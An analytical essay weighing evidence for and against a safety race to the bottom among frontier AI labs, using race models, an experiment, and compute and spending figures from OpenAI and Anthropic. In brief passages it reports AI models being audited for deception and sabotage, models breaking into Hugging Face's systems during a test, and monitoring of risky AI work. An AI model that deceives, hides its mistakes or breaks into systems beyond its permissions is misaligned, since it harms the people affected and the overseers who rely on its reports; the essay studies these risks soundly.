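# Evidence for and against a race to the bottom in frontier AI safety practice

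## What a race to the bottom in safety would look like

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because others do or might, and all end up with lower standards than each would prefer. The idea comes from the study of governments. Around 1890 New Jersey loosened its company law to attract businesses, and the fees they paid, from other American states. By 1904 the seven largest trusts in the country were all New Jersey corporations, and New York had relaxed its own law several times to keep up. In a 1933 dissent, the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described the contest as one "not of diligence but of laxity". He argued that states dropped their old limits because insisting on them seemed futile while a neighbour offered easier terms, not because they had come to think the limits undesirable. In 1974 the law professor William Cary applied the argument to Delaware,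 where 40 per cent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange were by then incorporated, and wrote of a "race for the bottom".

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the idea to AI companies. In their account, one company spends less on safety to move faster, its rivals do the same to keep up, and all of them finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier products. The argument depends on there being some advantage in being first, which the three researchers, all then at OpenAI, thought might be weak or absent. They also argued that drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not behave this way because regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it.

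### Three claims in one

The claim that frontier AI is in a race to the bottom combines three claims: that safety practice got worse, that competition grew, and that the growth in competition caused the decline in safety practice. Safety practice here means what a company does to find, reduce and report the harms its models could cause.

Any of the three can fail while the others hold. A company might drop a test because its engineers found that it detected nothing. A change of government might lead every company to relax its rules at about the same time, regardless of what its rivals were doing. Competition might also increase sharply without changing safety practice. Brandeis's observation about the states suggests checking the causal claim by asking whether the company still thought the abandoned standard was a good one and gave it up because of the other companies. If it had changed its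 mind about the standard, there was no race on that point.

"Worse" also needs a definition. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, notes that legal scholars who believe in a race to the top, the opposite process, disagree about whether the top means the strictest rule or the best one. The same ambiguity arises in AI. A model that answers more medical questions than its predecessor follows a laxer rule, but perhaps a better one. A laxer rule is worse only if it leads to more harm going undetected, unreduced or unreported.

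Not every race is a race to the bottom. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as rapid development for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk of unsafe releases. Such a race for speed can raise the danger even if no company lowers a standard.

### The companies and their documents

Nine companies appear repeatedly in the evidence. Five are American: OpenAI, which started the commercial competition by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are Chinese. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, and not all nine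 qualify all the time.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. For example, a model able to help with a biological weapon must have stronger protections before release. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety work.

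The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives its scores for a recent model from eight of the companies in mid-2026. "Open weights" means anyone can download and run the model.

| Company | Model and release | Weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Closed | 161.3 |
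| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Closed | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Closed | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Closed | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | Closed | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Open | 152.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | Open | 149.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | Closed | 148.9 |

### How far competition grew

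The claim that competition grew is the easiest of the three to support. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). From early 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the summer of 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

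The count of 17 changes is imprecise because the index gives each model a wide range as well as a score (158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158.2 to 169.2 for Claude Fable 5). If some of the 17 changes were as narrow as the difference between those two models, part of the turnover is noise. The Decoder also points out that the same chart shows how unusual GPT-4 was at its launch. Still, this kind of noise appears only when the leaders are close together, and the argument depends on that closeness. Askell and colleagues observe that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is of its nearest rival.

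Followers are also close behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the company gives away, scored within a point of what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored seven months earlier. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. It concluded that a company can hardly hold a market with a fixed level of ability, so it is under pressure to keep building better models or to excel at something else.

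Progress sped up over the same years. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Rivalry may not be the cause, since the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's later figures, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without that technique. Companies were also competing hard for staff. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists Meta's hiring of an Apple researcher in July 2025, on a pay package of more than $200 million, among the signs of commercial pressure.

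### Four patterns the evidence could show

It is harder to tell whether safety practice got worse, because no single index measures it. The available measures are partial and can move in different directions. One is the safety level, the absolute amount of effort in people, money or computing power. Another is the safety share, which is that effort as a share of a stated total, such as all staff. A third is the documents a company publishes, and a fourth is what it does when a safeguard slows it down or loses it customers. Four broad patterns are possible, and each implies different results on these measures.

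| Pattern | Safety levels | Safety shares | Documents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General decline | Flat or falling at most companies | Falling | Later and thinner; one company after another weakens its promises | Shorter tests, fewer delays, releases over the objections of safety staff |
| Stability | Growing in step with the company | Flat | Much the same from model to model | The same procedure whatever rivals do |
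| General improvement | Growing faster than the company | Rising | Fuller, with laggards copying leaders | More outside testing, more models held back |
| Divergence | Rising at some companies, flat or negligible at others | Rising at some, falling at others | A widening gap between the fullest and the thinnest | Some companies delay or withhold models while others ship |

Divergence describes how widely safety practice varies between companies, while the first three patterns describe the average. It can occur alongside any of them, and reporting only the average would hide it. The spread can also narrow. Magnuson argues that American states often copy laws that most other states already have, because a common rule has a known record, suits companies that operate across borders and is less likely to provoke federal intervention. He calls the outcome mediocre but satisfactory. AI companies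 have similar reasons to copy one another's safety frameworks. If they did, the weakest frameworks would improve and the strongest might get worse, so the average might not change.

A company's safety documents and its behaviour should be recorded separately because the two can differ widely. In a 2013 study of labour standards, the economists Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found that developing countries competed mainly by weakening enforcement of their labour laws, and much less by changing the laws themselves. An AI company could likewise leave its safety framework unchanged but rush the tests it requires. Where documents and behaviour conflict, behaviour should count for more, though outsiders see far less of it.

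Divergence is the most ambiguous pattern. It might be a lasting division of the market, with cautious companies serving customers who pay for caution. It might equally be the first stage of a general decline, if the careless companies gain ground and the careful ones lower their standards in response. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 on the second possibility. The researcher said that a lab may want to act responsibly, but "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to speed up. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires following the order of events to see whether the careful companies later relax and name their rivals as the reason.

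Evidence from a few days in early 2026 points in both directions. Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, keeping the promise only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company relax a safeguard or pledge because of what rivals do, and we would expect to see such clauses in a general decline. In the same period, Anthropic lost government business because it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Hours after the department acted, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal look more like divergence between companies. Axios reported both stories in one article, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

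If safety practices stayed the same or improved, that would rule out a race to the bottom in the strict sense. But competitive pressure may still have made them improve less than they would have with fewer or more distant rivals. Testing for this requires comparing the companies' practices with something other than their own past.

### Why a rising standard can still fall behind

A company can do more for safety every year and still leave the public less protected if its models become dangerous faster than its safeguards improve. Epoch AI's estimates of the pace of progress provide a rough illustration. Suppose a testing programme improved just fast enough to keep up with models that gained 8 index points a year, and continued at that rate after the models began to gain 15. After two years, the tests would be better than before but 14 points behind the models, which is almost a year of progress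 at the new rate.

The index measures ability rather than danger, which probably rises less evenly. In some fields, danger may stay low for years and then jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software without human help. Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 prominent organisations in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before the model's release. Epoch infers from the timing that AI is finding flaws at scale. Much of that work was defensive, since Anthropic's partners were using the model before its public release to find and repair flaws, but an attacker could use the same skill. Precautions against computer misuse that were ample for the models of 2025 could have become inadequate within a few months, even if nobody weakened them.

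Adjusting for what models can do sometimes favours the companies. If good tests show that a model cannot do something dangerous, spending less on that danger is not a decline in safety practice. A figure for safety effort therefore needs to be compared with both the company's earlier effort and what its current models can do. The second comparison is much harder, and most published measures include only the first.

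### Who argues what

Some of the strongest statements that competition is eroding safety come from people who have worked in the labs. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and blamed them for stalling regulation that might have ended the race. Felstead partly blames competition law, which makes companies wary of agreeing on safety measures with each other.

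*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments when speed provides decisive advantages". This claim depends heavily on the condition that speed provides decisive advantages. The text compares AI to a winner-takes-all contest, but a lead typically lasts seven weeks, which fits that comparison poorly. Askell and colleagues noted that a race without a finishing line can still reward speed if being ahead is worth something while it lasts. How much a temporary lead is worth is an empirical question that a count of index leaders does not answer.

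Some evidence points against a race to the bottom. Axios noted that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Defense Department. This suggests that some customers reward restraint, though a few days of downloads is weak evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, which Felstead cites as proof that rivals can cooperate on safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), though about catastrophe, denies that competition invariably reduces safety. It argues that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome, and that anyone who claims competition affects testing or release dates has to show this in the specific setting.

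## How competition could lower or raise safety effort

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes several teams trying to build the first true AI, each of which can get ahead by neglecting safety. The assumptions are crude, but they make it easy to see where the pressure to neglect safety comes from.

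### A race for a single prize

In the model, each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team does not care who wins.

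The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so with μ = 2 the skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams is worth twice as much.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. It is easiest to derive when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n). If that value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

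When e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams choose a safety level of s = 1, and there is no disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. Additional rivals make a small cut in safety less risky for a team, without making it more rewarding, because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(e × n − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. Both safety levels are again capped at 1. The table gives the probability of disaster from the formulas at e = 1.

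| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is the middle row at μ = 10, where only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others. Frontier companies are probably closest to the bottom row, since test scores for released models are public. If so, the leader's safety effort depends on how far ahead it is of the second company.

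The model has one decision, one prize and one disaster that ends everything. Real companies release AI models every few months and lose the lead about as often, so they have many chances to see what a rival did and respond. Several theoretical models from 2026 change these assumptions.

### What the newer models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect the result to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that they do this because a catastrophe hurts a firm whoever causes it, so the firm may as well try to win. In the model,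 extra resources always speed up the race, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend part of them on safety.

The effect of the number of competitors is less settled than this suggests. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more reduces recklessness. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If that is right, an average across companies is a poor guide to risk.

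Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the size of the forces involved. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab goes faster than the industry would jointly choose, for two reasons. Arriving early improves the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize that some lab will win in any case (the contest), and the lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds (the hazard externality).

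A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger enough. For a racing lab, the required reduction is N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ is the sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates. With Gan's values (3 labs, r = 0.25 per cent, π = 0.5, κ = 0.075), the required reduction is about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule that binds every lab, it is r, or 0.25 per cent, which is one thirty-third as much.

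| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Making the prize independent of speed removes 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if this is done first. If the hazard externality is removed first, making the prize independent of speed removes only 39 per cent. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent, but it fell to 44 per cent when Gan set the risk of a full-speed race at 25 per cent instead of 75.

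None of these figures is a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability and chose κ to reproduce that. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's main limitation here is that it fixes safety effort at 5 per cent of computing power and leaves out income from customers, so it explains why labs might go too fast but offers little evidence on whether they lower their standards. Its results also give reason for caution about measures of safety effort. When Gan imposed a safety share of 25 per cent, the racing labs spent all the rest on capability, and the risk fell only to 54 per cent. When a single lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others slowed somewhat too, but the risk was still 57 per cent.

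Rivalry can also produce restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Danger arises when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the simple kind they mostly study. When it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not, and in between either can happen. Under restraint, the firm behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen point and then waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up.

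The newer work also changes the role of information. In the 2013 model, knowledge of capabilities tends to increase the danger because teams choose once and cannot react. When firms can watch and respond, secrecy increases the danger because it lets a firm build a lead before its rival notices. Even with openness, firms may not stop. Using a companion model where stopping is permanent, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that learning sooner that a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster.

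Competition may even delay releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each either release a product now or test it for longer. If going first brings a large advantage, both release too early. But if their products are likely to share flaws and private testing is unreliable, each firm has a reason to wait and learn from the other's release.

### An experiment with pairs of players

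All of these models assume calculating players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed people playing a race game. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 of them, in 172 pairs, made after the first round. The game resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a personal setback.

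Each player acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

| Player's choice | Progress in the race | Payoff if rival is Safe | Payoff if rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 step | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 steps | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, far more than the rounds could pay, and tied players split the prize. However, a winner could lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

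The data supported neither of the researchers' main preregistered hypotheses. Players with a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those with 60 per cent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict the choice. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later. Their regressions suggest that this group chose Unsafe more often than the others, although a figure caption gives the opposite result.

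The findings about rivalry come from analyses the researchers devised after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that players responded to each other. In the fullest regression, a player who had just played Safe had 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of switching to about 65 per cent. In the regression the researchers had planned, which allows for differences between pairs, the coefficient is 0.282 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

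The effect in the paper's title, that players who lag choose Unsafe more often, is weaker still. In the fullest regression, each step behind multiplies the odds of Unsafe by 1.34, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent (p = 0.048), but only when both players had just played Safe. Adding up the coefficients shows that the effect almost vanishes if only the rival had just played Unsafe, and reverses if both had, with each step *ahead* multiplying the odds by about 1.2. The effect of lagging is no longer significant if the regression omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler version that assumes one effect for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps partly because playing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

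A laboratory game can show that a motive is strong enough to affect people who have no investors to satisfy or company to save. Based on this experiment, copying a rival's carelessness seems a more promising effect to look for in companies than becoming careless after falling behind. The experiment can't show how large either effect is among AI developers. Every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. The risk also fell only on the careless winner, whereas a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it.

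### When the market rewards safety

The case for a race to the top begins with customers, whom the game left out. A bank has little use for a model that invents figures, and a software company will avoid an agent that deletes its files. Liability makes the seller pay for some of the damage, and the seller's reputation suffers with other buyers. Training a model to do what its user intended also makes it a better product.

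*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a simple version of this punishment, in which there is some probability that buyers discover a developer ignored safety and abandon its product. Suppose that carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, as in the experiment, and that developers divide the market in proportion to speed. A careless developer with one careful rival then gets 60 per cent of the market instead of 50. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any final prize, carelessness lowers the developer's expected share once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six. That condition is not hard to meet if buyers can detect the neglect and care about it.

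Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that competition is already raising safety effort. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, cites results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, which uses long simulated conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour from a model. A second model scores the results. Jan Leike, now head of alignment at Anthropic, said these scores gave his team its first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", a number that engineers can work to improve. Over 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored substantially better while becoming more capable. Rinehart infers that the pressure to release better models gives developers a strong incentive to build better alignment tools.

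The scores are evidence of improvement, but they do not show that competition caused it. Rinehart notes that xAI was an exception, though it had the same rivals. Training towards a score can also improve the score faster than the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Rinehart says there is no guarantee that the trend will continue through the next large jump in capability.

His argument also covers some dangers much better than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt other people. Trout argues that markets add to the pressure of liability for product accidents and small risks, but provide too little discipline for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is useful apart from the case for insurance.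 It applies to AI roughly as follows.

| Failure | Who suffers | Can the customer see it? | Commercial reward for preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, broken code | The customer | Usually, and soon | Strong |
| Leak of a client's data | The customer and its clients | Often only afterwards | Moderate |
| Help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Outsiders | Hardly ever | Weak, and negative if the safeguard blocks legitimate work |
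| Loss of control over a model | Potentially everyone | Perhaps not before it happens | Weak, except where the same fault also annoys customers |

Liability makes a company bear only part of the harm from a large disaster, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster as a $100 billion one. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Labs also partly share a reputation, so a grave accident at one would damage them all, and each has less reason to pay for prevention. Trout adds that rivals benefit from safety research they did not fund.

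Deception is an important intermediate case because a model that conceals its mistakes is a nuisance to a programmer and might endanger everyone if it were more capable. Work that customers pay for could therefore also protect outsiders. Rinehart and those who expect a race to the bottom probably disagree mainly about how much it does so.

### Predictions that separate the two mechanisms

Both mechanisms could operate in the same company, on different risks. They still imply different things about what an outsider should see.

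| Observation | If rivalry lowers safety effort | If the market rewards safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| Work on harms to outsiders | Shrinks relative to work on reliability | Grows along with it |
| A rival drops a safeguard | Others soon do the same | Others keep theirs and advertise the difference |
| The leader's advantage narrows | Its tests get shorter and it delays fewer models | No particular change |
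| A company has a public safety failure | It keeps its customers and changes little | It loses customers, and its rivals tighten their own safeguards |
| A company falls behind | It cuts safety effort to catch up | It copies the leaders' safeguards to win customers |

The prediction about laggards needs the most care because companies that are behind often have less money and less capable models, which may need fewer precautions. They could therefore do less for safety even if rivalry had no effect on them. Comparing leaders and laggards on a single date cannot separate these explanations from the effect of rivalry. Following one company as it falls behind and catches up would be more informative. xAI seems to fit the prediction, since it was the exception in Rinehart's account and had the lowest score of the eight companies in Epoch AI's index in mid-2026. But the Petri results are from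 2025 and the index score is from 2026, so they do not show that xAI fell behind first.

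## Spending and computing power: absolute amounts and shares

Several of those predictions concern how much effort a company puts into safety, which can be measured in staff, money or computing power ("compute"). By any of these measures, the amount devoted to safety can rise while its share of the company's total falls, if the total grows faster.

Suppose a company grows over a few years from 500 employees, 50 of whom work on safety, to 5,000 employees, 200 of whom work on safety. The number of safety staff has quadrupled, but their share of the workforce has fallen from 10 per cent to 4 per cent because the company is ten times as large. It would need 500 safety staff to keep the old share. The company could announce that it has four times as many people on safety, a critic could reply that the share has fallen by more than half, and both would be right.

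Whether the fall matters depends on how the work grows with the company. Some safety work stays about the same. Once engineers have written a test for knowledge of biological weapons, they can run it on every later model, and a filter for dangerous requests takes about as much work to design for a million users as for a hundred million. Other work, such as investigating suspicious accounts, grows with use. Suppose that the models are no more dangerous than before, and that 40 of the original 50 people did fixed work and 10 did work that grows with the company. After tenfold growth the company needs 40 + 100 = 140 people, so its 200 are more than enough. With the proportions reversed, it needs 10 + 400 = 410 and has fewer than half of them, even though the share is 4 per cent in both cases.

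### Which total to divide by

Each possible total answers a different question and has its own weakness.

| Safety effort divided by | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | How much of the company works on safety? | Falls when the company hires salespeople |
| Research staff | How are the researchers divided between making models abler and making them safer? | Much research does both |
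| Training or research compute | How is the scarcest research resource divided? | Misses safety work that needs few chips |
| Revenue | How much of its income does the company put into safety? | Falls in a boom even if nothing changes in the laboratory |
| Number of releases | How much attention does each model get? | Treats a minor update like a major new model |
| Size of the risk | Is the effort enough? | Nobody can measure the risk well |

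Research staff and research compute are the most useful totals for assessing the claim that companies trade safety for speed, because those resources produce speed. Revenue is better for judging what a company could afford. The public cares most about the last row, the only one for which no company could supply a figure even if it wanted to.

### Two figures of 20 per cent at OpenAI

The best-known pledge in the industry to devote a share of computing power to safety came from OpenAI. In July 2023 it promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over four years, to "superalignment", research on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, Fortune reported that the company had not kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders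 had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20 per cent. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

The pledge was hard to check because its wording did not specify how much compute OpenAI had secured or how much the team would receive in each of the four years. The company could have claimed in 2024 that most of the allocation was still to come. The total was also based on the compute secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 1,000 over the next four years, the pledge would be worth 20 units, or 2 per cent of what the company used. The share of compute going to safety could therefore have fallen throughout the period even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full.

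This is some of the better evidence for a decline, since people inside the company described a specific commitment and shortfall. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The chips that did not go to superalignment probably went to competing products and models. But chips were scarce in those years, and a company without close rivals would also have had to ration them.

OpenAI's second figure of 20 per cent refers to the computing cost of monitoring its riskiest work. OpenAI introduced the monitoring system in August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers.

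Monitoring overhead is measured against the compute used by the jobs being monitored, not the company's total compute. If a training job needs 100 units and monitoring adds 20, the overhead is 20 per cent, and monitoring takes 17 per cent of the combined 120. Its share of the company's total also depends on how much of the company's computing is monitored. At the same overhead, monitoring would take about 2 per cent of the new total if it covered a tenth of all computing, and about 9 per cent if it covered half.

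The two figures also cover different things. The pledge was for research into future systems, which might have produced methods that other companies could use. The overhead goes to monitoring present systems as they operate. It grows automatically with the work it covers, whereas a research team has to request computing power. The overhead is therefore not evidence that OpenAI finally delivered its 20 per cent.

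Still, OpenAI accepted this large new overhead while its rivals were close, which counts against a simple story of decline. But competitive pressure might reduce the overhead, since a rival that monitors less can do more training with the same chips. If the overhead is lower in a year, it could mean that OpenAI is monitoring less carefully or that it has found a more efficient way to monitor.

### Anthropic's accounts

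On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than three times as much as in 2024. The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The research row is an estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, because Anthropic treats compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split.

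| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Training, research and internal use (estimated minimum) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion | |

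Anthropic made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Mint reported that a longer version of the prospectus in November showed revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of the year and $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute.

None of these figures is for safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Reuters reviewed a confidential draft in September and found no amount for safety research. In the public version, Anthropic divides its main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, along with training new models.

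In the draft, Anthropic warned investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. It also said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive. A race could reduce safety work under these conditions, but Anthropic's statements do not establish that it cut any.

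Leaving the safety budget out of a prospectus is weak evidence that the budget is small, because a prospectus is written for investors, who may worry that a company will spend too much on safety as well as too little. Mowshowitz, a blogger who closely follows AI companies, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

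A month before the public filing, Anthropic published its own figures for safety's share of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The share was about 12 per cent within the part of that research driven by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little help. Anthropic called both figures conservative and warned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

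The 6 per cent figure covers only one week, so it cannot show a trend, but combining it with the accounts shows how much the choice of total matters. Suppose that Anthropic had devoted exactly 6 per cent of its research compute to safety in both half-years. The growth rates are real, but this scenario is hypothetical, and the research row above may include more than Anthropic counts as research.

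| If safety always took 6% of research compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level | $72 million | $356 million | Up nearly fivefold |
| Share of research compute | 6% | 6% | Flat |
| Share of all compute | 3.1% | 4.0% | Up |
| Share of revenue | 6.2% | 2.2% | Down by almost two-thirds |

An unchanged policy would thus look like an improvement, stability or a collapse, depending on the total used for comparison. Anyone who reports that a laboratory's safety spending fell "as a share" needs to say which total they mean. Revenue is about the least informative total for a company whose revenue grew 14-fold in a year.

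### What the other companies publish

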